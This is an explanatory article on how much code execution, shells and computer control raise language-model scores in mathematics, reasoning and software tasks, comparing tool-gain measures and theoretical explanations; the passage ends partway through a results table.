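# Measured capability gains from giving language models code execution and computer control

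## What is being compared when a model is given code or a computer?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A text-only model has no way to run code, search or act on a computer. It can still answer exam questions, draft a contract or write a program, but not run it. If someone asks it to multiply two nine-digit numbers, it has to write the answer one token at a time, without a calculator.

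Developers remove these limits by connecting the model to other software. The narrowest connection, and the simplest form of code execution, is a Python interpreter, which runs a short program the model writes and returns the printed result as text. A shell, the command line of an operating system, adds files that persist between commands and lets the model install and run almost any program. A network connection lets it fetch documents and software, and send data out. Computer control means operating the machine as a person would, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so the model can use programs that have no command line. These kinds of access overlap, because a shell usually comes with an interpreter and a model that controls the screen can open a terminal window. "With tools" may therefore mean a calculator in one study and a full computer with internet access in another.

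Researchers have measured what access to code execution or a computer adds in mathematics, general reasoning, software repair, desktop work and the search for security flaws. The results matter for safety because people sometimes find it reassuring that a system only outputs text. If a model fails a task in text but succeeds once it has a shell, its text-only result was a poor guide to what it could do.

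### The agent loop on a small task

A model uses a tool by writing a request, such as a command to run, which ordinary software outside the model carries out. That software, called the scaffold or harness, also supplies the prompts, tools and memory. Its core is the agent loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which the scaffold executes. After a tool call, the scaffold appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The text grows with each round, so a long job can exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once.

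In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a virtual Linux machine with internet access and three tools, one each for running shell commands, editing files and ending the session. One small example of why this can help is a task that asked for three sentences about medieval history, all with the same number of characters and no words in common.

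In turn 3 of the record, the model writes a helper script that counts characters and lists the words in each sentence. In turn 4 it runs the script on its drafts. The output shows that the sentences are 90, 95 and 91 characters long and that two of them share the word "the", so the drafts fail both conditions. By turn 12 the model has stopped revising by hand, and it writes a program that tests every combination of political, religious and legal sentence templates against the two conditions. In turn 13 it runs the program, which finds 363 combinations that pass. The model then has to save one of them in an answer file, where the scaffold collects the result, and call the tool that ends the session. If the model never called that tool, the scaffold would stop the run after 100 turns.

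The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stayed the same from turn 3 to turn 13. Only its input text changed, and by turn 13 that text included facts about the model's own sentences that it would have had great trouble working out by writing alone.

### Five ways access can raise a score

The medieval sentences show two separate benefits. One is exact computation, since a program can count characters, multiply or solve an equation without error. For some tasks, this accounts for nearly all of the gain. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests models on questions that call for PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Access to the simulator raised the scores of five stronger models by between 15.0 and 41.5 percentage points above each model's better result without tools.

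The other benefit is feedback on errors. The model could see that the lengths 90, 95 and 91 were wrong and act on that. A text-only model can reread its draft for mistakes, but it checks the draft with the same abilities it used to write it.

A third way a computer can help a model is by giving it access to outside information. Cheng and colleagues describe a chemistry task in which the model had to predict the properties of compounds given only their names. It installed a Java runtime, downloaded a library that converts chemical names into molecular structures, and worked from the structures.

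Files can also serve as working memory. In another example, a model given industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens searched for a keyword, read only the lines around each hit, and wrote a script to extract the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 60.5% of long-document questions correctly with the documents in the prompt and no sandbox. Its score fell to 11.9% when a sandbox was available but the documents stayed in the prompt, and was 61.8% when the documents were in the sandbox as files. The files mostly made up for a loss that the agent loop had caused, plausibly because documents of that size leave little room for a growing history. The clearer benefit was in token use, which fell from about 103,000 to about 13,000 per question for one smaller model, Qwen3-Coder.

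The last of the five is the ability to change something. Bolin points out that an agent's tool calls can modify the machine it runs on, so its output includes more than its final message. A programming agent's main product is often the edited code. A text-only model can describe an edit, but a person has to make it.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, may reward only some of these. A mathematics contest with a single number as the answer rewards computation and checking, but not the ability to change anything. Test designers may also deliberately block one of them, as Cheng and colleagues did when they reworded their problems so that models with internet access could not simply look up the answers. A software benchmark that runs hidden tests on the repaired program can reward all five. So a tool that adds only two points on an examination may still make a large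 difference to what the system can do elsewhere.

### Three measures of one difference

The simplest measure of the benefit is the tool gain, which is a model's score with tools minus its score on the same tasks without them, in percentage points. It can be negative. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, ran each trained model twice on the same 6,431 questions, first with image-zoom and code tools and then with the tool descriptions removed, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. Questions that the model answered without calling a tool still counted in both runs, which is the right choice because having access to a tool includes being able to leave it unused.

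Two other measures use the same pair of scores. One is the ratio, with / without. The other is the share of remaining errors removed:

(with − without) / (100 − without)

Suppose that tools raise a weak model's score from 5% to 10% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. Both gain 5 points, but the weak model now solves twice as many tasks, while the strong model solves only slightly more. The strong model improves more when measured by errors, because its failures fall by half, from 10 to 5 per hundred tasks, while the weak model's fall by about 5%, from 95 to 90. The table compares these invented cases with two real pairs that Cheng and colleagues measured on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

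| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain (points) | Ratio | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (invented) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | 5% |
| Strong model (invented) | 90 | 95 | 5 | 1.06 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26.0 | 41.5 | 15.5 | 1.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 10.1 | 1.12 | 83% |

Tools helped Qwen3-Coder more than GPT-5 when measured by tool gain or by ratio, but helped GPT-5 far more when measured by errors removed. The measures disagree partly because GPT-5 started at 87.8% and could have gained at most 12.2 points, however good its tools were. A falling tool gain in newer models is therefore weak evidence that tools have stopped helping them.

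The better measure depends on the use. Someone who relies on every answer cares about errors, and halving them is a big improvement. Someone who can retry many times and recognize a success, as software attackers often can, cares more about the ratio of success rates. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% cuts the average number of independent attempts needed from 20 to 10, while raising it from 90% to 95% barely reduces that number.

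Both of these measures are unreliable near the ends of the scale. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tested whether extra search tools help models find the code that needs changing. The smallest model went from 1.3% to 7.2%, a ratio of about 5.5, and still failed more than nine times in ten. The share of errors removed is just as unstable near the top of the scale, where one or two questions can make up half of the remaining errors. GPT-5's 83% reduction in errors corresponds to about three problems out of thirty, although each problem was run sixteen times.

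The errors-removed measure comes from physics teaching, where it is called normalized gain. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) traces it to Richard Hake, who used it to compare introductory mechanics courses with more than 6,000 students in total. It also recounts later work in which the choice of measure affected the conclusions about learning and equity. The choice can also change which AI agent appears to gain more. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents gain from "skills", which are packaged written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. In one scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 23.2 points and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8, yet GPT-5.5 removed a slightly larger share of its remaining errors (32.6% against 31.8%) because it started from a much higher score. These figures measure gains from skills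 rather than tools, since the agents had tools in both conditions, but tool gains can be calculated the same way.

The measured gain also depends on the scoring rule. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), another test of skills, gains across models ranged from 5.1 to 7.4 points under loose scoring and from 5.8 to 19.2 points under strict scoring.

### Three kinds of comparison

Measuring the gain from tools requires running the same model on the same tasks with tools and without them (the tool-free arm). Counting how many successful runs contain tool calls is not enough, because a call in the record does not show that the tool mattered. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent wrote code that reloaded and displayed the same photograph, then answered. A model without tools got the answer right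 on the first try. Across the paper's tests, at least one of two tool-free models could also solve 93.2% of the problems that one image-reading agent solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that another solved. Both were open research agents working on images, so the percentages may not hold for a frontier model with a shell, but a tool call would not show that the tool mattered there either.

The measured gain depends on what the model has in the "without" condition. In Bellam's study, the 4-billion-parameter model found the right code in 7.1% of cases from the problem description alone, in 11.4% when it could search and read files, and in 21.4% when it also had the extra search tools. Its gain is about 14 points from the first baseline and about 10 from the second. Bellam calls the smaller figure the "tool gain". The study also tested placebo tools that looked identical to the real ones but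 returned random code from the same project. For most models the placebo made no difference, which is good evidence that the benefit came from the information returned rather than from having more tools.

Other comparisons keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Code execution does not explain this difference of almost 36 points, because ARC Prize tested it separately in a third scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults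 with hidden tests. In those results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33.6% of the faults in one scaffold and 53.6% in another. Such comparisons measure how much scaffold design matters, but not how the model would have performed without tools.

Another kind of comparison tracks scores over time. In the same survey, a deliberately minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent resolves 52.8% of the faults with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. The 24-point rise is real progress, but the model and the amount of reasoning it was allowed changed between the two results, while the tools hardly did. Without a test without tools at each date, we can't tell from such scores whether the tools' contribution grew, shrank or stayed the same.

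A tool-free baseline is hard to obtain for software repair. Cheng and colleagues report no tool-free score on SWE-bench Verified because, they say, its tasks inherently need a sandbox. A text-only model cannot open the project's files, so someone has to choose which ones to paste into its prompt, and its score will depend heavily on that choice.

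## How much does a Python interpreter add in mathematics, and is the gap closing?

The gain from code execution is easiest to measure in mathematics. Most tests ask for a single number, so a text-only model can attempt every question without anyone having to choose which files to paste into its prompt. The measurements go back to 2022, when language models still often made mistakes in school arithmetic.

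### A word problem in prose and as a program

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (short for program-aided language models), had a model answer word problems by writing a short program instead of a worked solution. In one of their examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. Reasoning in prose, a model added 93 and 39 to get 132, worked out 200 − 132 − 6, and answered 62. As a program, the solution looks like this:

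```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter runs these lines and gets the correct answer, 74. The prose answer is wrong because the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. Its arithmetic was correct, so an interpreter evaluating the same formula would have produced the same wrong answer. If writing a program helped here, it helped before any code ran, perhaps by making the model name each quantity.

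The study covered thirteen tasks. Eight were sets of school word problems, three involved keeping track of objects or dates, and two called for a fixed procedure, such as counting the vegetables in a list. The main model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Its prompt included a few solved examples, written as prose in one condition and as programs in the other. Each program ran once, after the model had finished writing, and the model never received the result. The measured gain therefore comes from exact computation and the change of format, not from feedback on errors.

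On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, Codex scored 65.6% when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when it wrote programs, a gain of 6.4 points. Gao and colleagues built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The prose score fell to 23.1% and the program score to 61.2%, so the gain grew to 38.1 points, and programs eliminated about half of the errors made in prose. They also compared prose solutions to 25 questions before and after the numbers changed, and found nearly identical reasoning in 16 of them, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused most of the drop. Arithmetic cannot be the only cause, because the program score also fell by almost 11 points, even though an interpreter handles seven-digit numbers as easily as single digits.

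The paper's best-known result is a 15-point lead on GSM8K over PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that reasoned in prose. This lead overstates the gain from the interpreter because it compares two different models. The paper's model, Codex, already beat PaLM-540B by 8.7 points when it reasoned in prose, so more than half of the lead came from the choice of model.

In another 2022 result, which anticipated later ones, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4 when Codex answered each GSM8K question forty times and only the most common answer counted. Prose solutions scored 78.0% and programs 80.4%. Spending more computation on text had provided part of the benefit of an interpreter.

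### Training models to mix reasoning and code

Codex learned the program format from a few examples in its prompt. Developers have since trained models to use code by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that earn a reward. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on 38,000 problems. The model could run Python in an agent loop, and the limit on rounds rose from two to four during training. A correct final answer earned 1 and anything else −1. Using code earned no reward by itself, but by the end almost every response contained code.

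One problem in the paper asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number with |z| = 4. Working in text, the trained model substituted z = 4(cos θ + i sin θ), reduced the real part to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, and recalled that the maximum of such an expression is √(324² + 432²). It used Python only to evaluate the square root, which is 540. A text-only model got the same answer by a longer route, so the tool gain on this problem was zero.

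The gain from code was large on harder tests. Bai and colleagues report scores with and without code for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same small model that they did not train further. Code raised its score from 8.1% to 25.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and from 75.0% to 78.8% on MATH500, an easier set of competition problems.

The comparison between scores with and without code is less reliable for the model the researchers trained themselves. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed code execution, which they attribute to its having come to rely on the interpreter. Its score without code therefore understates what the same training effort could have produced in text alone, which exaggerates the gain from the tool. Code that runs can also still lead to a wrong answer, as in 36% of the model's wrong responses to AIME problems, where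 all the code executed without error.

Bai and colleagues also compared their code-using model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of about the same size that reasons at great length in text. The text-only model averaged 44.7% across three competition tests, and the code-using model averaged 34.4%. But the text-only model used about 13,800 tokens per problem, while the code-using model used about 1,700.

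### Pairs on the AIME

The AIME is a good test of whether the gap is closing, because laboratories have reported scores on it for years. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each year's two exams contain thirty problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The cleanest comparisons with and without tools come from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. OpenAI trained both models to work with or without tools, depending on their instructions, so both test conditions match their training. It tested them at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model reasons before answering.

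All of the scores are for AIME 2025. For two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, the scores with Python come from OpenAI's launch announcement in April (OpenAI, 2025). Their scores without tools, and GPT-5's, come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published in August. GPT-5's score with Python deserves less trust because it comes from Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a website that collects results. The small Qwen model is there for contrast.

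| Model and effort | Published | Without tools | With Python | Tool gain (points) | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 2025 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 15% |
| o3, high | Apr/Aug 2025 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 86% |
| o4-mini, high | Apr/Aug 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | Aug 2025 | 37.1 | 57.5 | 20.4 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | Aug 2025 | 72.1 | 90.4 | 18.3 | 66% |
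| gpt-oss-20b, high | Aug 2025 | 91.7 | 98.7 | 7.0 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | Aug 2025 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 22.5 | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | Aug 2025 | 80.0 | 91.6 | 11.6 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | Aug 2025 | 92.5 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025/Apr 2026 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 5.0 | 93% |

Models in the middle of the performance range gained the most points from a Python interpreter. The Qwen model gained less than gpt-oss did at low effort, plausibly because it often had no workable plan to turn into code. The strongest models gained the least because they had few errors left to fix.

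Part of the gain on the AIME comes from a change in the task. The examiners wrote the test for people with pencil and paper, and OpenAI has remarked that access to a computer makes it meaningfully easier. For example, a program can use a single loop to count the numbers below 1,000 that satisfy some condition, while a person would need a clever argument.

### Did the gap shrink or did the test run out?

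The gpt-oss rows come close to a controlled experiment because the weights and problems stay fixed and only the amount of reasoning changes. For the larger model, the gain from Python fell from 22.5 points at low effort to 5.4 at high effort. But at high effort the model had only 7.5 points left to gain without Python, so the share of errors removed rose from 45% to 72%. If longer reasoning had made the interpreter redundant, that share should have fallen.

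The results on AIME 2024 are less consistent. As effort rises, the share falls from 44% to 38% to 19% for the larger model, and goes from 33% to 30% to 49% for the smaller one. The 19% is weak evidence because it comes from a gain of 0.8 points, about a quarter of one problem.

The same model card also reports results on a scale without a maximum, which is better evidence on this question, though the results are for programming contests instead of mathematics. Codeforces, a contest website, rates competitors using Elo, the rating system used in chess. With tools, gpt-oss-120b gained 58 rating points at low effort, 160 at medium and 159 at high. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 159 points means an expected score of about 71% against the version without tools. The smaller model lost 115 points at low effort, gained 66 at medium and gained 286 at high. On this scale, better reasoning did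 not shrink the gain from tools. Running code helps more directly in programming contests than in mathematics, so this is only suggestive evidence about mathematics.

The gap on the AIME has closed in points mainly because text-only models now score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for an interpreter to help. Reasoning in text has replaced some of what the interpreter used to do. On AIME 2025, both gpt-oss models scored about as well at medium effort with Python as at high effort without it (91.6% and 92.5% for the larger model), so the interpreter helped roughly as much as one step up in reasoning effort. It helped less than that on the 2024 papers. Reasoning in text can take many tokens, though, and at high effort the smaller model wrote more than 20,000 per problem.

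Memory may also account for part of the high scores, and an interpreter adds nothing when a model already remembers the answer. In preliminary runs for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The paper treats this as a sign of recall but not proof. Still, two problems are worth 6.7 points, about as much as a strong model gains from the tool.

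Harder problems would again leave room for Python to raise scores. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses problems that professional mathematicians wrote for it, and those in its top tier can take experts weeks to solve. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 26.3% on FrontierMath with Python, but published no matching score without it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on the top tier with web search and code execution available, and that result also has no tool-free score for comparison.

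By 2026 there was also little room left for improvement here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath's top tier, where GPT-5 scored 22%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists a best score of 100% on both that tier and a mock AIME. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra omit the AIME and give only one FrontierMath score per model, with no second run without tools for comparison. Even such a run could reveal very little about the gain from tools if it also scored near 100%.

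### Gains by type of problem

Bai and colleagues sorted the problems in AIME 2024 and OlymMATH, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, into four subjects. Code brought substantial gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, where the interpreter handled long calculations in which a text-only model accumulates errors. The gain in geometry was marginal. Reinforcement learning with the interpreter increased the gains in the first three subjects but did comparatively little for geometry.

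Their explanation is that solving a geometry problem depends on setting up the right figure and relations at the start, and a program built on the wrong ones calculates the wrong thing. The failed solution they print fits this explanation, as does the bakery problem. But the test used a 7-billion-parameter model, and splitting thirty AIME problems among four subjects leaves only a handful in each. The result also covers only Python, not software in general. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, pairs a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. Its successor and another system together came within one point of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

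Difficulty matters as well as subject. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) divided AIME problems into simple and complex ones and found that frontier models lost 24.03% of accuracy on average on the simple ones when they had tools. This seems to conflict with the table above, in which every model gained overall. The way the study sorted the problems may explain the difference. The number of simple problems varies between groups of models, so the label probably depends on how a model did without tools. If problems are chosen because a model has just solved them, its accuracy on them will almost inevitably fall on a second run, with or without tools. Tools may still cause some of the loss, but 24% is probably an overestimate.

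### Olympiad proofs without tools

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full written proofs. Using a program to find the right number earns few points, so the contest shows what models can do where brute-force calculation helps least.

In July 2025 two text-only systems each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), reaching the gold-medal standard. OpenAI's experimental model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with "no tools or internet", according to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Three former IMO medalists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. The president of the IMO confirmed the score of Google DeepMind's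 Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind, 2025). Willison reports that Gemini also worked without tools or internet access, though Google DeepMind had given it good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

The best-documented case is *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition entry based on Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system had no proof checker, no other external tools and no internet access. The official graders gave it 30 points, one more than gold required. Three versions of the model wrote 384 attempted proofs for each problem. Two of them then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgments gave full marks. Otherwise it sent up to sixteen of the best attempts back for revision along with the criticisms, for at most eight rounds. The competition run produced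 about 2.3 billion tokens. "Without tools" here means without outside computation, and the system still did far more than read each question and write down an answer.

Changing a model's scaffold can raise its score more than adding an interpreter. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 problems in two scaffolds, the model developer's own coding agent and AutoFyn. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0, while Claude Fable 5 completed the contest in both scaffolds. Both scaffolds are agent harnesses, so these differences don't measure the gain from adding tools. No model ranked below Claude Fable 5 solved Problem 3 in either scaffold, in eighteen runs.

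At least one of the highest scores that year involved tools. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports the first perfect scores by AI, from systems built by Huawei and Xiaohongshu. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) describes a certified 42 from a scaffold that wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. That system scored 12 points higher than Nemotron's, but the difference can't be credited to the tools because the models and scaffolds also differ.

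### A proof checker is not a calculator

Nemotron's result also shows a weakness of text-only systems. Its own judgments implied a total of about 32 points, as did those of a separate jury of models, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models scored the proofs higher than the graders, who gave them one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot because adding more model judges did not remove it.

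A proof checker could catch such mistakes. Lean, the most widely used one in this work, is a language for writing proofs in which a program can verify every step. Python can compute a value or test a conjecture on a million cases, but passing those tests does not prove the conjecture for all numbers. Lean can certify the general statement if the model finds a proof and writes it in Lean.

That translation can introduce errors. For the 2024 olympiad, human experts had to translate the problems into formal language before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could start, and some solutions then took up to three days. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that produces both an ordinary solution and a Lean proof. On the 2026 problems, the proof had to pass Lean's check, and a judge then had to confirm that the formal version covered everything in the ordinary one. The judge's check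 matters because Lean checks only the formal statement it receives. If the translation drops a case, Lean can correctly certify a weaker theorem than the problem requires.

Developers do not always report which of these aids a model had when it contributed to research mathematics. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but did not say in the announcement whether the model ran any code. The result therefore can't be counted as one that a model reached in text alone.

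## Why would running code make a model reason better?

To solve a problem by writing a program, a model must already know the method, because the interpreter only carries out the steps it receives. So it is not obvious why running the program should help with problems that the model fails in text. One possible explanation is that a text-only model cannot reach some solutions at all. Another is that it can reach them, but only by writing more text than its token budget allows or than it can keep free of mistakes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) argues for both. For a Python interpreter, the evidence favors the second explanation, and two experiments from 2026 come close to isolating it.

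### A proof that tools enlarge what a model can produce

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible complete output. Lin and Xu call a complete output, including any tool calls and their results, a trajectory. For a given prompt, a model's support is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero. A chance of one in a trillion is useless in practice, so they also define the empirical support, which contains only trajectories with a probability of at least some threshold ε.

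An earlier theorem holds that reinforcement learning in text alone can make a correct solution more likely but can't discover one that had a probability of exactly zero. A later theorem builds on this and holds that a tool gets past the limit. For some threshold ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of that of the model with a tool, meaning that the model with the tool can produce everything the text-only model can, and more.

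The first half of the proof shows that a model with a tool can still write anything the text-only model can, because it can always leave the tool unused.

Lin and Xu illustrate the "something more" with a hypothetical problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle, a black box that returns a random m-bit string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. A model with access to the oracle gets the string in one call, while a model without access has to guess and succeeds with probability 2^−m. If the string has 20 bits and the model with access writes the full solution half the time, the text-only model writes it about once in two million attempts. For any threshold between those two probabilities, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with access but not in that of the text-only model.

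The two halves of this proof use different definitions of support. The first half uses the plain support, while the second works only with a threshold, because even a wild guess has a probability above zero. Access to a tool can also make a text solution less likely. Suppose a model writes a certain proof 10% of the time, but uses Python in half of its attempts once Python is available. The proof's probability falls to 5%, and with a threshold of 8% it is no longer in the empirical support. Lin and Xu's experiment shows that real models do lose some problems, in this way or others.

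A bigger weakness is that the proof relies on a random oracle, whose output by definition cannot be reproduced by any calculation, while everything Python computes follows known rules. Lin and Xu suggest SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, as a practical counterpart, but its rules are public and a person with enough time could apply them by hand. The proof fits a search engine or a laboratory instrument better than an interpreter, because these return facts that reasoning alone could not supply. Lin and Xu extend the argument to search engines informally in an appendix.

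The theorem also proves only that such problems exist, not that they are common. When Guo and colleagues disabled the tools of their image-reading agents, performance did not consistently collapse, and sometimes improved.

### Possible in text, but at what cost?

In principle, a model could replace the interpreter with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, prove this for idealized versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If an algorithm takes t steps on an input of length n, the chain of thought needs on the order of t × log²(n + t) tokens. Earlier constructions needed about t². The proof uses three nonstandard designs. One has to grow wider as the task gets longer, another reasons in vectors instead of words, and the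 third has an extra recurrent layer. The proof also doesn't show that training would produce such a network, or that the network would avoid mistakes. But it does suggest that text-only models are limited by how many tokens they can use and how reliably they reason, rather than by the lack of an ability that only an interpreter could provide.

The budget can be a severe limit. Lin and Xu compare two ways of checking ten million numbers for some property. As a program, the loop takes a few dozen tokens:

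```
for i in range(10_000_000):
    check(i)
```

In prose, the model has to write out "for n = 1, I perform the check", then repeat this for every other number. The table uses estimates of ten tokens per number, which is low for any nontrivial check, and thirty tokens for the program.

| Numbers to check | Tokens as a program | Tokens in prose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 30 | 16,000 |
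| 10,000,000 | 30 | 100,000,000 |

Lin and Xu capped responses at 16,384 tokens in their experiments, so a model checking numbers in prose would reach that limit after about 1,600 numbers. The full loop would take about 100 million tokens, a hundred times as many as a million-token context window can hold.

They turn this into a second theorem. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget, which covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything sent to and from the tool. For any budget, once the problem is large enough, some strategies are feasible only with the tool.

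This theorem is more useful than the first, but it applies only when the data doesn't have to pass through the model's context. Lin and Xu's example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns takes one line of Python, but the equations have a million coefficients, and a model that has to copy them into its program saves far fewer tokens. The theorem also compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, while a good mathematician might avoid the loop. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 takes ten million steps by brute force but one step with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Finally, the budget counts tokens, not running time. A loop over 10^18 numbers is just as short to write, but at ten million steps a second it would run for about 3,000 years.

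On some tasks, real models use more reasoning tokens as the input gets longer. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. It proves that, in a simplified model of how transformers pass information along, the number of reasoning tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had proved similar limits for another idealized design. When Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, its token use grew roughly in proportion to the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on 101 bits, and its accuracy on the longer strings fell to about 75%. One short line of Python can compute the answer. Longer inputs don't always require more reasoning, though,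 since the models could find the largest number in a list almost perfectly without any reasoning tokens.

### Small errors over many steps

Even a model with unlimited room would have to avoid mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half:

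t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. To have an even chance of finishing the ten-million-step loop, a model could make no more than about one error per 14 million steps.

Their experiment isolated execution. The models received a dictionary that paired words with numbers and a list of words to look up, and only had to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering directly without a chain of thought, was almost perfect on the first word but had less than a 50% chance of getting through the fifteenth without a mistake. Its errors were not independent, contrary to the formula's assumption. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterward.

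Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, and they could handle much longer tasks. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Text-only models do have a limit, but it rises as models improve, so a task that needed an interpreter for one model may not need it for the next.

### Taking execution away after a success

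Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a puzzle whose length they could control. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) The puzzle is a hidden formula over zeros and ones in which 1 + 1 = 0, so a sum equals 1 only when an odd number of its terms equal 1. Each term has its own on/off switch and three of twelve variables, and it equals 1 only if all four are 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 worked examples of the formula, and must name the three variables in the next term. A random guess among the 220 possible answers is right about 0.45% of the time.

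The solution is mechanical. For each example, the model calculates the known terms and subtracts them, which leaves the value of the new term. The three variables it has to find are the ones that equal 1 in every example where the new term equals 1. About half the switches are on in any example, so with 127 known terms the model has to evaluate about 2,000 terms in all. One mistake can make the answer wrong, but a program can do the whole calculation in a few lines.

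Koplow and colleagues gave the puzzle to two frontier models at high reasoning effort, with and without code execution.

| Known terms | Model | Correct without tools | Correct with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
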